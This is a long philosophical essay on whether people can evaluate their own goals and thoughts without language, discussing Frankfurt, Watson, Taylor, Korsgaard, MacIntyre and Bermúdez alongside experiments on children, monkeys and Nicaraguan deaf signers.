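
The answer may differ between kinds of thinking. Gennari (2025), in *Situating language in higher-order cognition*, proposes that people use language when it helps with the task they are doing. For example, if someone has to remember a shade of colour for 30 seconds and then pick it out from two similar ones, the task is easier if her language has different names for the two, because she can remember the name. But if people label every chair in a series "chair", they later find it harder to tell which chairs they saw.

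Gennari suggests that words are especially likely to play a part when a task has no clear right answer. In one experiment, Spanish speakers decided which of two events was more like a third. Their choices followed the distinctions that Spanish emphasises, but only if they had described the events beforehand. Gennari says researchers still need to find out which tasks involve language, and whether people use it deliberately.

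The question of whether a promotion is worth having also has no clear right answer. On this proposal, language is likely to influence the employee's judgement even if she could reach one without it, and recently used words may count for more than they should. She may judge the promotion by the phrase "look after yourself" if her friends have just been telling her to do so, or by the word "scapegoat" if she has just called her colleague one. Which language she is speaking may also matter, because experiments have found that speaking one of their languages can bring to mind, for bilingual people, the values of the culture in which they use it.

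## What it means to evaluate one's own goals

An experimenter who wants to know whether people can judge their goals without words must first decide what counts as judging a goal. An employee who turns down a promotion may have judged it unworthy of her, or she may just be tired. Several philosophers have tried to define this kind of judgment, and they give language very different roles in it.

### Wanting a desire to win

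Harry Frankfurt published "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" in 1971, and Watson (1982) reprinted it in *Free Will*, an anthology. Frankfurt defines four terms:

- A *first-order desire* is a desire to do or not to do something. The employee wants to keep quiet and get the promotion, and she also wants to clear her colleague.
- Her *will* is the first-order desire that actually moves her to act.
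- A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire.
- A *second-order volition* is a desire that a certain desire be her will.

A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave their drug to understand them better, without wanting to take it. He has a second-order desire to have the craving but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to move him to act.

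Frankfurt explains why volitions matter by imagining three addicts, all with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates it and struggles against it, but always fails. The willing addict is delighted with it, and would try to renew it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, may be torn between taking the drug and leaving it alone, but he does not care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt's wantons include all very young children, all animals that have desires, and perhaps some adults.

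A wanton can reason about how to get what he wants, and he can wait for it. He could solve every planning puzzle described so far.

If the employee wants to act on her wish to clear her colleague, but ambition keeps her quiet, she resembles the unwilling addict, though her ambition is presumably easier to resist than a drug. If she is glad that ambition keeps her quiet, she resembles the willing addict. In both cases she has evaluated her goal in Frankfurt's sense. That sense requires very little, because he says that second-order volitions express evaluations only in that they are preferences. A person may form them on a whim, and they need have nothing to do with morality.

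Frankfurt requires reason, because he thinks only a rational creature can become critically aware of its own will, but he never mentions language as a condition. He also thinks that only humans seem to form second-order desires, though he allows that members of another species could. Bermúdez adds a premise to this account when he argues that such desires need sentences.

### Why the higher desire should have the last word

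Suppose the employee wants her honesty to win. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asks why this second-order desire should have any special authority, since it is only another desire in the conflict. She might be a wanton about her second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails. A third-order desire would not help, because the same question arises about it.

Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He wrote that when someone commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no question about them. Watson finds this arbitrary if it means only that the person refuses to consider any higher orders. If the commitment is more than a refusal, then the explanation depends on the commitment rather than on higher-order desires, and she could just as well commit herself to a course of action without considering her desires.

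*Desires and Beliefs* (2014) reports that Frankfurt later added that the agent must be *satisfied* with her higher-order desire. In "The Faintest Passion", a lecture published in 1992, he explained that being satisfied means having no inclination to change one's condition. Because satisfaction is the absence of an inclination, it does not need the approval of a still higher desire. To rule out mere inattention, he required that this absence result from the person's understanding of her own state of mind.

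This reply stops the regress, but it doesn't give the employee any reason to take one side rather than the other. A schemer who understands himself perfectly may not want to change. Frankfurt was mainly trying to explain what makes a desire a person's own, and a goal can be entirely a person's own and still be bad.

Watson instead distinguishes desiring from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see no value in doing so, not even value that other considerations outweigh. More often, people see some value in what they want but want it more than they think it deserves, which is probably how the employee feels about the promotion.

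Watson distinguishes a person's *valuational system*, the considerations that lead her to judge what she should do, all things considered, from her *motivational system*, the considerations that move her to act. The two overlap a great deal, since someone who was never moved by a supposed value would not really hold it. When they diverge, she may act intentionally but unfreely, because her own motivation prevents her from doing what she most values.

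This bears on the first premise of the argument for language, that evaluating a goal requires making it an object of thought. For Frankfurt, the employee must think about her *wanting* the promotion. Watson thinks that people more often ask which course of action is worth pursuing, and that desires about their desires follow from the answer. On his view, she can evaluate her goal by thinking about the promotion and the colleague, without thinking about herself. The premise is easier to accept on Watson's reading, but it then gives less support to the idea that evaluation requires thoughts about thoughts.

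Watson's account leaves unclear whether a person must be able to put her values into words. He says that her values are the principles and ends that she "articulates" in a cool and honest moment as defining a good and defensible life. This seems to assume that she can state them, though he gives no argument that she must. He also admits that it is something of a fiction to credit most people with articulate life plans. Oxford University Press' *Gary Watson*, a study guide to his essay, mentions the worry that the account demands too much of children and people with Alzheimer's disease. A stroke patient who can no longer say what she values raises the same worry. It would be strange to conclude that she lost her values when she lost the ability to state them, so it is probably better to treat articulation as the usual evidence of a value and not as part of what a value is.

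Watson also shows that using evaluative words is not enough to evaluate a goal. Someone raised to think "divorce is wicked" may keep saying it and feeling guilty, although she no longer sees any reason to stay married. Watson classes her aversion with the appetites because it persists independently of her judgement. The employee's "people look after themselves" might be a similar habit.

Neither account guarantees that an agent's standards are good, or even that she acquired them freely. In his introduction to the anthology, Watson asks whether the indoctrinated citizens of *Brave New World* might have perfectly effective second-order volitions. He concedes in a note that the difficulty applies equally to his own view.

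### Noble and base

In "Responsibility for Self" (1976), Charles Taylor starts from Frankfurt's idea but thinks there are two ways to evaluate a desire.

In *weak evaluation*, a person weighs what she wants. She may put off lunch, even though she is hungry, so that she can both swim and eat. Wanting something is enough to make it good, and she gives up something she wants only because circumstances prevent her from having both it and something she wants more.

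In *strong evaluation*, a person judges her wants by contrasts such as noble or base, courageous or cowardly. Wanting something is then not enough to make it good, and she may reject a want that she could easily satisfy.

If the employee evaluates weakly, she might weigh the promotion against the sleep she would lose over it. Her objection would disappear if she found that she slept well. If she evaluates strongly, she might judge it cowardly to let her colleague take the blame, and sleeping well would not change that. Taylor argues that this conflict does not depend on circumstances. Someone who has to choose between eating and swimming at lunch could do both with a longer break, but the employee can't give in to her impulse and still act courageously, because courage partly consists in resisting such impulses.

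Taylor argues that strong evaluation needs a vocabulary. Nobody can understand courage without some idea of cowardice, just as nobody can have the notion of red without other colour terms. Introducing a new term changes what the old ones mean. Because a strong evaluator has words for these contrasts, she can say what makes one option better than another. A person who only weighs her wants cannot, though she may feel that one option attracts her more.

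The comparison with colour seems to support a weaker conclusion, that contrasting concepts come in sets. It leaves open whether a creature could have such a set without a language. Many animals can tell red from green without words for either. Taylor could fairly reply that sorting colours is not the same as having the concept of red, but he would then need a further argument that the concept requires the word.

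Taylor also argues that putting a motive into words can partly change it. He imagines a man who overeats and sees his struggle as one between dignity and degradation. Someone persuades the man that the only real issue is his health, because cake raises his cholesterol and will stop him enjoying other things. The man still aims to stop eating cake, but Taylor thinks his desire to stop has become a different one.

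The two desires differ in what would satisfy them. If a drug cancelled all the effects of cake on the body, the man who cares only about his health could take it and eat as much as he liked, but the man who felt degraded by his cravings would still have them to overcome.

Motives can change in this way because some of them consist partly in how a person understands what she is doing. Calling a table brown doesn't change the table. But the man could not feel degraded without seeing himself as somehow beneath what he ought to be, so when he gives up that description, the feeling fades or becomes something else. The employee might feel a vague unease about her silence that a long walk could relieve. Once she has called the silence a betrayal, she may instead feel guilt, which a walk won't relieve.

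Taylor does not think people can make their motives whatever they like by choosing the right words. A self-deceiving description misreports a motive and also distorts it. His essay *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* rejects both the view that self-knowledge matches a fixed object and the view that believing something about oneself makes it true. People can succeed in understanding themselves more clearly, but doing so also changes what they were trying to understand.

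A review of Taylor's later book, *The Language Animal*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the view of language behind this. Some theories explain language by the purposes it serves, and assume that one can describe those purposes without mentioning language. He prefers theories on which language is *constitutive*, meaning that it makes new purposes possible. If he is right about guilt and degradation, language is the medium of some evaluations and not only a tool for them.

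Taylor's position has a tension, though. He says that people's deepest evaluations are attempts to express a sense of what matters that is "largely inarticulated". Their words can express this sense more or less accurately, so it must exist in some form before they find the words. If this sense counts as strong evaluation, then strong evaluation does not need words, although words reshape it. If it doesn't count, Taylor has to explain how something short of an evaluation can make one description of a motive more accurate than another.

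Taylor's later definition of strong evaluation leaves more room for evaluation without words. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) quotes his 1989 account of strong evaluations as distinctions between right and wrong, or higher and lower, that do not depend on our desires and offer standards for judging them. Taylor does not mention a vocabulary there. Meijer's own example is a person eating ice cream on a beach who sees a child drowning. She cares about her desire to save the child in a way that she doesn't care about vanilla or strawberry, and it is not obvious that she needs words to do so.

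Taylor also denies that people choose their strong evaluations. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who had to decide between staying with his ailing mother and joining the Resistance, and concluded that he could only choose, without any reason to settle it. Taylor replies that if choice had created the two claims on the young man, he could have escaped the dilemma by declaring one of them void. The employee can't cancel her colleague's claim on her that way either. This is also a problem for Frankfurt if a decisive commitment is supposed to do more than make a desire her own.

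### Asking whether a want is a reason

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard offers a different answer to Watson's question about authority. She thinks a person who notices an impulse can step back from it and ask whether it is a reason to act. In her view, other animals are conscious of the world but not of their own impulses as things to accept or reject. She later defended this position against the primatologist Frans de Waal.

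The employee wants the promotion. Korsgaard would have her ask, "Is my wanting it a reason to keep quiet?" She cannot answer by pointing to how strongly she wants it, because she is asking what that strength should count for. She has to consider the principle she would be acting on, perhaps that one may let an innocent person take the blame when one benefits from it. Then she asks whether she can endorse acting on that principle, given how she understands herself, for example as a colleague or as a human being.

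On Korsgaard's account, a desire gets its authority from the person's endorsement. Frankfurt asks which desire she wants to win, which she could answer with a bare preference, but Korsgaard's question calls for a principle. People also endorse bad principles, however. In a comment printed in Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity*, G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso might reflect and endorse his code of loyalty. Korsgaard replies that anyone who values such an identity is also committed to valuing humanity.

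Her argument about stepping back does not involve language. Language appears later in the book, when she argues that reasons are public rather than private to each person, and compares linguistic consciousness to a town square. Her account of reflection does not depend on showing that people need a sentence to express a general principle before they can consider it, though this seems plausible.

MacIntyre, by contrast, holds that reflecting on one's reasons requires a language with many uses. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), he grants that dolphins have reasons for what they do, and he prefers to call them "prelinguistic" rather than "non-linguistic" because they can learn to understand symbols. But so far as we know, he says, they have not gone on to reflect on those reasons.

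He has a partial answer to the charge that he merely assumes this. His ideal is the *independent practical reasoner*, who can give her reasons to others as well as act on them, and giving reasons to others requires some means of communication.

We still need an argument to show that a creature that cannot give its reasons to others is also unable to judge them. MacIntyre would not have to say, either, that good people are constantly rehearsing their reasons. A woman whose village in France sheltered Jews during the Second World War recalled that there had been no decision to make, because people needed help. She could say this when someone asked her, and giving a reason may require no more than that.

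### Hesitation, restraint and regret without words

All these accounts treat evaluation as something behind the behaviour, so each sets its own condition for counting a wordless act.

| Account | Role of language | What a wordless act would have to involve |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Not mentioned | Wanting one of one's desires to be the one that moves one |
| Watson | Apparently assumed, in "articulates" | Judging a course of action worth taking, whatever one's appetites |
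| Taylor | Argued for | Rejecting a want as unworthy and not merely as costly |
| Korsgaard | Absent from the argument about stepping back | Asking whether an impulse is a reason |
| MacIntyre | Essential, allegedly without argument | No act would count unless the agent had a language |

Hesitation alone meets none of these conditions. A dog that stops halfway between its dinner and its owner's whistle may simply have two desires of about equal strength. Frankfurt says that a wanton can have such a conflict. Taylor says that his dog "evaluates" a steak positively, in the sense of wanting it, but he denies that the dog can evaluate the desire. Korsgaard would count the pause if the dog spent it considering whether either desire was a reason to act, but that pause would look the same as one caused only by conflicting desires.

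Self-restraint is only slightly better evidence. A chimpanzee that leaves one sweet alone to get four is acting like the hungry swimmer who postpones lunch. Taylor's account would class this as weak evaluation at most, and Frankfurt's would allow that a wanton could do it. Watson would ask whether the restraint came from a judgement about what was worth doing or from a stronger appetite for four sweets. He thinks that animals, as we normally think of them, have only appetites and perhaps passions.

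An animal that tried to get rid of a desire, as the unwilling addict does, would be stronger evidence that it evaluates its goals. But Watson points out that any unsatisfied desire can be unpleasant, which gives a person reason to get rid of it, with a cold shower for example, whether or not she thinks that what she desires is bad. An observer would have to find the animal resisting a desire it could have satisfied without harm or loss to itself, and then rule out fear and training as explanations.

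Regret seems the most promising of the three, since it comes after the act, when the temptation may have gone. But Frankfurt's wanton will be partly dissatisfied whatever he does, because he cannot satisfy both of his conflicting desires. Darwin's swallow, picturing the young it left behind, might feel a similar dissatisfaction. For Frankfurt, its remorse would count as evaluating its own goals only if it wished that a different desire had moved it. Taylor would also require it to see leaving as unworthy, not only as painful to remember.

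The two imagined people from the start of the argument show where these accounts disagree. The stroke patient who gives up the promotion may still apply distinctions she once learned in words, so she could pass every test except perhaps a literal reading of Watson's "articulates" or of MacIntyre's requirement. The deaf adult who never learned a language is a harder case. If he gives up an advantage because he wants his kindness to win over his greed, he has evaluated his desires in Frankfurt's sense. He has also done so in Watson's sense if he judged the advantage not worth taking.

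Taylor's 1976 essay implies that this man cannot evaluate strongly, because he has no vocabulary of contrasts, though Taylor's 1989 definition might include him. MacIntyre's account excludes him whatever he does. If MacIntyre is only defining the phrase "evaluating reasons", nothing the man does could prove MacIntyre wrong, but we would also learn nothing about the man from the exclusion. If MacIntyre means that such a man could not ask himself whether his greed was a good reason, he is making a claim about minds, which needs support beyond the definition.

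## Whether thinking about one's own thoughts requires sentences

Suppose the employee writes down, "If I keep quiet, he gets the blame and I get the job." She may have had the same thought before and forgotten it. Now that it is on paper, she can reread it, change "he gets the blame" to "I let him take the blame", or show it to a friend who disagrees. In *Magic words* (1998), Andy Clark argues that language is a tool that turns problems too hard for an unaided brain into ones it can manage, much as a slide rule turns a hard calculation into reading a scale.

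In *Embodiment, Action, and Cognitive Extension*, Clark explains that when someone puts a thought into words, it becomes an object that she and other people can think about. He says creating this object requires "no thoughts about thoughts". If it did, she would have to be able to reflect on her thoughts before she could acquire this means of reflecting on them.

Clark (2005), in *Word, Niche and Super-Niche*, applies the idea to habits. He imagines a chess player who keeps losing because she brings her queen out too early. She never decided to do this; it is a side effect of her other tactics. Once she notices the habit, or somebody tells her about it, the sentence "don't get your queen out early" runs through her head whenever she reaches for the piece. With practice she can do without the sentence. In the same way, the employee might learn that she goes quiet whenever honesty would put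 her at a disadvantage. She could hardly have judged this habit before she knew she had it.

Symbols can also make new thoughts possible without any grammar. Clark describes chimpanzees that learned to use one plastic token for a pair of identical objects, such as two cups, and another for a pair of different objects, such as a cup and a shoe. They could then judge whether two pairs showed the same relation, which chimpanzees without the training could not do. The experimenters suggested that the trained animals recalled the token for each pair and then had to compare only the shapes of the two tokens instead of two relations. The relations they learned to judge were between objects, however, and not between their own thoughts.

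Clark believes that only minds with language are partly transparent to themselves. His examples show at most that words are a very good way to make a thought or habit available for inspection. Bermúdez thought Clark's account was correct but incomplete, because Clark still needed an argument that only words could do this.

### An argument that only sentences will do

Bermúdez calls thinking about thoughts *intentional ascent* and thinking about words *semantic ascent*. He claimed in his 2003 book *Thinking without Words* that intentional ascent requires semantic ascent. The claim covers only conscious thinking, as when the employee asks herself whether she has good evidence that her colleague would do the same to her.

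He gave his most detailed argument in 2018. Bernués and Jorba (2025), in *Bermúdez’s view on inner speech*, set it out in nine steps, which one can condense slightly:

1. When people reflect on their thinking, they consciously take one thought as the object of another.
2. So they must represent the first thought in a form that is available to consciousness.
3. Any such form must resemble either language or an image.
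4. It must also show how the thought is built from its parts.
5. Images do not show this, but sentences do.
6. The sentences must belong either to a public language or to an innate language of thought.
7. Nobody is conscious of sentences in a language of thought.
8. So people can reflect on a thought only when they represent it in a public-language sentence.

Bermúdez illustrates what he means by a thought's parts with the thought that a church is to the left of a Chinese restaurant. To have this thought, a person must also be able to think other things about the church and to think of other things as being to the left of each other. The sentence has separate words for these abilities, while a picture of the street shows everything at once without separating them.

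Bermúdez thinks that people mostly use inner speech when they think about their own thoughts, but he accepts that they can also reflect on sentences that they say aloud, hear or write down, such as one on the employee's envelope.

In the 2003 book, Bermúdez also applied the claim to second-order desires. If the employee wants to stop wanting the promotion, she is thinking about a desire whose content is that she gets the promotion. If the argument works, she can hold that content in mind only in a sentence. A creature without language could then want things but could not want its own wants to be different. Combined with this argument, Frankfurt's account would support the strong claim.

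The eight-step argument applies to the evaluation of goals only if people evaluate goals by thinking about their desires. Watson holds that they usually think about the options instead.

*Thinking without Words* offers a different argument for a similar conclusion. Bermúdez holds that a creature needs intentional ascent to use logical concepts such as "not" and "every". If so, a creature without language could not consider the rule that nobody should let an innocent person take the blame, even when thinking only about the world. An antelope might still treat each lion it meets as dangerous without thinking that every lion is dangerous.

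### Weak points in the argument

Butterfill (2004), in *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez*, complains that Bermúdez merely states that "not" requires thinking about thoughts. Someone who thinks that the cat is not here is thinking about the cat and doesn't seem to be thinking about whether a thought is true. Bermúdez himself acknowledges that she isn't thinking about truth in the way she is thinking about cats. Butterfill asks how an ability she isn't using could be necessary for having the thought. Without an answer, the argument from logic gives little support to the strong claim.

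The argument about reflection has a different weakness: it works by elimination. Bermúdez rejects images, maps and a language of thought, and concludes that only public-language sentences remain. But he also says that we have little idea what form thinking takes in creatures without language. Butterfill points out that Bermúdez cannot have ruled out that form if he does not know what it is. Elimination also does not explain why the sentences people use to communicate should be the only things that let them examine their thoughts.

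Lurz (2007), in *In defense of wordless thoughts about thoughts*, argues that Bermúdez confuses a thought with its vehicle, or a vehicle with whatever holds the thought in mind. An employee's *thought* might be that her colleague is innocent. Its *vehicle* is whatever carries the thought in her head, perhaps an unconscious sentence in a language of thought. To keep the thought in mind, she may attend to something else, such as an image of his face. Lurz sees nothing incoherent in this. The image does not need to show the thought's structure, because the vehicle already has it. Similarly, a string round someone's finger can remind her to buy milk even though no part of it stands for milk.

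Bermúdez could reply that a string is fine for remembering to buy milk but useless for checking an argument. This is reasonable for some kinds of reflection. To decide whether "he would do the same to me" justifies keeping quiet, the employee has to consider how the two thoughts are related, and a picture of his face won't help her much. But someone who hates a craving may need only to single it out and wish that *this* would stop. A second-order desire seems to require less structure than an evaluation of one's reasons, and Bermúdez treats them alike. Bernués and Jorba make a similar point about attributing beliefs to others, which they think does not obviously require a format that displays the belief's structure.

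Maps are a more promising alternative than pictures. A map has separate symbols for a church and a restaurant, which can be rearranged. If someone lays a map of closed roads over a map of her route, she can see that they conflict without saying anything to herself. But Bermúdez thinks she can evaluate the maps only by treating each one as a statement, and that people know how to compare only statements in words.

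Martínez-Manrique and Vicente (2010), in *‘What the…!’ The role of inner speech in conscious thought*, reply that inner speech needs interpreting too. Much of it consists of fragments such as "the meeting!", and even complete sentences rarely settle exactly what the speaker means. They see no reason why an image could not bring a thought to consciousness if such words can. A chairperson can tell a speaker that her time is up by saying "no time" or, just as effectively, by pointing to a watch.

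The chairperson's case shows that people have several ways to bring a thought to mind, but checking the thought may be harder. A map can show that a route crosses a closed bridge, but it has no obvious way to show that the bridge might be closed, or that a man does not deserve what is about to happen to him. An agent with only maps could probably find some conflicts among its thoughts, but not the ones that trouble the employee.

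### Thinking without words or images

Some people say they have thoughts that involve no words, images or other symbols. If they are right, step 3 is false, because conscious thoughts do not have to resemble either language or an image. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique, in *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking*, report that such thoughts occurred in 22 percent of the moments sampled with Hurlburt's bleep method. One person reported them in 80 percent of samples, while a quarter of the participants never reported any.

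A woman called Dorothy was dragging her feet along a carpet when the bleep sounded. She had just had a thought without experiencing any words. She would put it into words as "pick up your feet—it sounds like an old lady", and she was sure that this fitted the thought better than "I should pick up my feet". Dorothy was evidently criticising her own behaviour, so her case is a possible counterexample to the view that self-criticism needs sentences.

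The philosopher Peter Carruthers suspects that people like Dorothy are using words or images without realising it. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique find this unlikely because the same people report inner speech at other times, and it is unclear why they would overlook their words only sometimes. They were also typically surprised to find themselves thinking without words, so they were not just reporting what they expected.

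Bernués and Jorba argue that when an interviewee calls such a thought "this thought", she is thinking about a thought she has not put into words. However, the interviewer asks her to describe it in detail, so she has usually found a sentence for it by the time she has examined it. Dorothy's remark about her feet is better evidence that people can have a critical thought without words than that they can examine one without words.

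Vicente and Martínez-Manrique also propose that a wordless thought is inner speech that stops very early, before the brain sends any command to produce words. Dorothy could choose between two nearly identical English sentences, which suggests to them that English grammar had already shaped her thought. If they are right, Bermúdez is wrong about what has to be conscious, because a person can think without conscious words. But she could do so only because she had learned a language, so wordless thoughts would give critics of the strong claim less support.

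### What the experiments test

Bernués and Jorba consider Bermúdez's position "empirically untenable". They rely partly on studies of children under six or seven, the age at which they think inner speech develops.

In 2024 Antonia Langenhoff and colleagues taught children aged four to six to recognise "blickets", a made-up category of toy. The children pointed out which toys they thought were blickets and said how sure they were. Then an adult gave her own answers. When she disagreed, the children became less confident, but only if the experimenters had introduced her as an expert. Children she had disagreed with also looked harder for more information afterwards. The younger children did not differ significantly from the six-year-olds. Bernués and Jorba see this as a clear case of children consciously considering how well the evidence supports a belief.

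In the same year, the psychologists Gardier and Geurten tested children aged two and a half to four and a half. The children chose which of several items they remembered, then pointed to a picture of a confident or doubtful character to show how sure they were. They could also ask for a clue when they thought they had answered wrongly.

These studies may show that young children can think about their own beliefs, but neither shows that they can do it without language. All the children could understand speech, and the age at which inner speech begins is disputed. The blicket experimenters asked questions such as how sure the child was that certain toys were blickets, which put her belief into a sentence for her. Pointing to a doubtful face avoids part of this problem, but a child could do that because she feels hesitant, without considering any particular thought.

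Bernués and Jorba regard articulatory suppression as stronger evidence. In 1981 Jonathan Evans and P. G. Brooks asked people to judge whether conclusions followed from premises. Here is one of the arguments that Bernués and Jorba give as an example:

- If it is not a triangle, then it is not red.
- It is not red.
- Therefore, it is not a triangle.

The conclusion does not follow, because a blue triangle would make both premises true and the conclusion false. Participants who had to repeat a counting sequence aloud while they judged the arguments did no worse than the others and answered faster.

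This is good evidence that people can judge an argument without repeating it to themselves. But the experimenters had expressed the argument in sentences, and Bermúdez accepts that people can reflect on someone else's sentences. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether they could have judged the argument if nobody had put it into words.

Studies of how adults understand other people's beliefs avoid this difficulty by using films without speech. In 2011, Baudouin Forgeot d'Arc and Franck Ramus showed adults silent cartoons, stopped each one at a moment of suspense, and asked which of two endings was more plausible. Some endings made sense only if the viewer considered what a character believed. Some participants had to repeat every word they heard through headphones while they watched. Repeating the words made them worse at the task overall, but it did not especially impair their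 understanding of beliefs.

The psychologists Newton and de Villiers reached the opposite conclusion in 2007, after finding that adults failed a wordless false belief task while repeating speech. In 2012 James Dungan and Rebecca Saxe used films of actors dressed as animals, in which a rabbit hid some carrots and a cat moved them, sometimes while the rabbit was away. Repeating speech made it harder for participants to choose the right ending, but so did reproducing a rhythm. As in the planning experiments, the failures in the 2007 study may have come from doing two things at once.

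The film studies make it doubtful that adults need a sentence each time they work out what somebody believes. But all the participants had spent years talking about people's beliefs, so the results don't show whether someone who had never learned a language could do the same.

Bernués and Jorba also give an everyday example. A man sees a light on in his flat when his partner should be teaching. He remembers a newspaper headline about a public holiday and that schools finish early on such days, and concludes that she is at home, perhaps without saying any of this to himself. The example is plausible, but he thinks about the light, the holiday and his partner, and need not think about his own beliefs. He would be thinking about them if he began to wonder whether he had remembered the headline correctly.

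A defender of Bermúdez might give up the claim that people need sentences to reflect, and say only that they need them to justify their conclusions. If someone asked the man how he knew his partner was at home, he would have to answer in words. Bernués and Jorba doubt that Bermúdez means this, and they think a person can be justified in a conclusion without having put the reasons into words. That seems right, since the man had good reasons before anyone asked for them.

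### The problem of fragments

Even if people always used inner speech to reflect, it might not show how a thought is built from its parts, as Bermúdez needs it to. For example, the condensed fragment "supermarket" does not show the structure of the thought "I need to go to the supermarket before it closes." Bermúdez accepts that such fragments are usually poor tools for reflection. Bernués and Jorba think he then faces a dilemma.

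If unconscious processes supply the missing meaning, "supermarket" expresses the thought as well as the full sentence does, and the extra words are superfluous. If instead the extra words matter because they show more of the thought's structure, it is unclear how many words are enough. Philosophers such as Frege and Russell held that the wording of everyday sentences hides the structure of their meaning. Showing that structure properly might therefore take a logical formula, and hardly anyone talks to herself in logical formulas, even when reflecting carefully.

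Bermúdez answered in June 2026. On the first half of the dilemma, he says the unconscious processes might interpret a sentence either after it appears in consciousness or before. If they did so after, they would produce a second representation with a clearer meaning, and the sentence would indeed be redundant. But a person checking an argument would then be conscious of it twice, once in words and once in the clearer form, which does not match what people experience. He thinks it more likely that the processes finish before the words appear, so that the words are already interpreted when a person becomes conscious of them, as a friend's remark usually is.

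He adds that the role of inner speech is to make a thought available for reflection, which it can do even if other processes have determined what the thought means. He says he never claimed that inner speech determines the meaning.

This explains how an inner sentence can be useful even though unconscious processes fix its meaning. It also weakens the case against other formats, because if the brain can attach a definite meaning to the word "supermarket" before a person becomes conscious of it, it might do the same for an image of the shop. Bermúdez would answer that the image doesn't display the thought's parts. A single word doesn't display them either, which is presumably why he doubts that fragments contribute much to reflection.

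Bermúdez is more convincing on the other half of the dilemma. He requires only that a sentence keep the parts of a thought separate, not that it reveal everything a logician might want to know. Ordinary sentences do this well, and people can use further sentences to clear up ambiguous ones. "Every farmer beats a donkey" might mean that all the farmers beat the same donkey or that each beats a different one. Medieval logicians explained such differences in Latin, without modern notation. Logicians also normally have to start from a sentence to put a thought into a formula.

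### Simpler abilities that look the same

Bermúdez replies to the experiments as a group. He argues that each kind of thinking about thoughts has a simpler counterpart that does not require language, and that the experiments may have tested the counterpart instead. For example, a chimpanzee might keep track of what a rival can see without representing what the rival believes.

If he used this reply to treat every success by a creature without language as something simpler, no experiment could count against him. He needs an independent reason to think that two abilities are involved.

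In research on uncertainty in animals, it can be difficult to tell whether an animal is judging its own memory or reacting to how hard a test looks. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, let them choose whether to take a memory test. A correct answer earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing, while declining the test earned a less attractive pellet. On some trials they had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate when they had chosen to take it than when they had no choice, and they declined more often when Hampton had not shown them a picture. They had to decide before they saw the possible answers, so they could not have been reacting to how hard the answers looked.

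A monkey that declines the test is responding to the state of its own memory, much like a toddler who asks for a clue, but it may not be thinking about its memory. A weak memory could produce a feeling of doubt that makes the pellet more attractive. The monkey would then act on its doubt as a hungry person acts on her hunger, without considering whether she is right to be hungry. Even if the monkey is thinking about its memory, it would be judging whether it remembers something, not whether what it wants is worth having.

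Research on false beliefs provides better evidence for two abilities. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-old infants looked longer when an adult searched for a toy where it was, although she had not seen it move there. The infants seemed to expect her to act on her false belief. Other psychologists questioned whether the infants understood her belief at all.

A 2009 study by Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas makes the infants' success seem more puzzling. Deaf people in Nicaragua had no shared sign language until schools began to bring deaf children together in the late 1970s. The children created one, and younger pupils learned it from them and made it richer. Pyers and Senghas compared adults who had learned the early form as children with adolescents who had learned the later form, using a false belief task that required little language. The adults used few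 signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and generally failed the task. Over the next two years, some of them learned more of these signs, and their understanding of false beliefs also improved.

As infants, these adults presumably had whatever ability Onishi and Baillargeon's infants had. Yet they failed the test after decades of experience with other people. This suggests that the test measures a different ability from the one the infants had, which gives Bermúdez's distinction some support that does not depend on his theory.

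The result gives his theory only limited support. The Nicaraguan adults could already produce sentences in a public language, so having sentences was not enough. They may also have needed particular signs, or the conversations about people's thoughts in which people learn them. The study was small, and the researchers could not randomly assign people to learn more signs, so something else may have changed during those two years.

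### Which claim survives

The Nicaraguan study fits the developmental claim best. Language seems to help people learn to think about false beliefs, and PH, the patient with aphasia, could still do so after losing much of his grammar. But this evidence concerns only false beliefs. An adult might need certain words to learn that other people can be wrong, but not to learn that she would rather not have one of her own desires. Nobody has done a similar study of second-order desires, testing whether people judge their own wants differently as they learn to talk about them.

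The weak claim is easy to defend. The employee can return to a sentence written on an envelope, correct it and show it to someone else, but she can do few of these things with a feeling of unease.

Bermúdez has not established the strong claim, because he has not shown that sentences are the only way to examine a thought. The experiments have not refuted it either, since the human participants had language and the monkeys may have been doing something simpler. The claim is least plausible for someone who merely wants a craving to stop. It is most plausible for the employee when she has to see that "he would do the same to me" is no reason to let him take the blame, because it is hard to imagine how she could work that out without a sentence. But this is also an argument by elimination, and there may be a way nobody has imagined.

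## What makes an evaluation moral, and whether it needs words

Suppose the employee decides not to let her colleague take the blame. If she decides this because someone might find the email that clears him, she has judged the plan risky, and she might return to it once the email is gone. But if she thinks the plan is wrong, losing the email makes no difference. The philosophers R. M. Hare and Allan Gibbard both tried to explain what the second kind of judgement adds, partly through the way people talk.

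### Reversing the roles

Hare's answer, in *The Language of Morals* (1952) and *Freedom and Reason* (1963), is that moral judgements are both *prescriptive* and *universalisable*. They are prescriptive because, if the employee sincerely judges that she ought to speak up, she is telling herself to do it. They are universalisable because she must make the same judgement about every relevantly similar case, whoever is involved. An order such as "shut the door" is only prescriptive, since it commits the speaker to nothing about other doors. Someone who calls a car red must say the same of any car of exactly that colour, so his statement is universalisable, but it doesn't tell anyone to do anything.

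A universal rule can be very detailed. The employee's rule might mention a lost client, a promotion and an innocent colleague. But it cannot mention particular people, so she cannot exempt herself by name.

Hare illustrated the test that follows from this with a creditor who wants to put his debtor in prison but owes money to a third man. For the employee, the test has four steps:

1. She considers the judgement "It is all right for me to keep quiet."
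2. She must then also accept "If he were in my position and I were the suspect, it would be all right for him to keep quiet."
3. She imagines that case vividly, giving herself her colleague's hopes and fears.
4. If she cannot accept his silence in that case, she has to withdraw the judgement about her own.

Hare is asking what she says now about a case in which she would be the suspect, not what she would say as the suspect, since almost any suspect would object.

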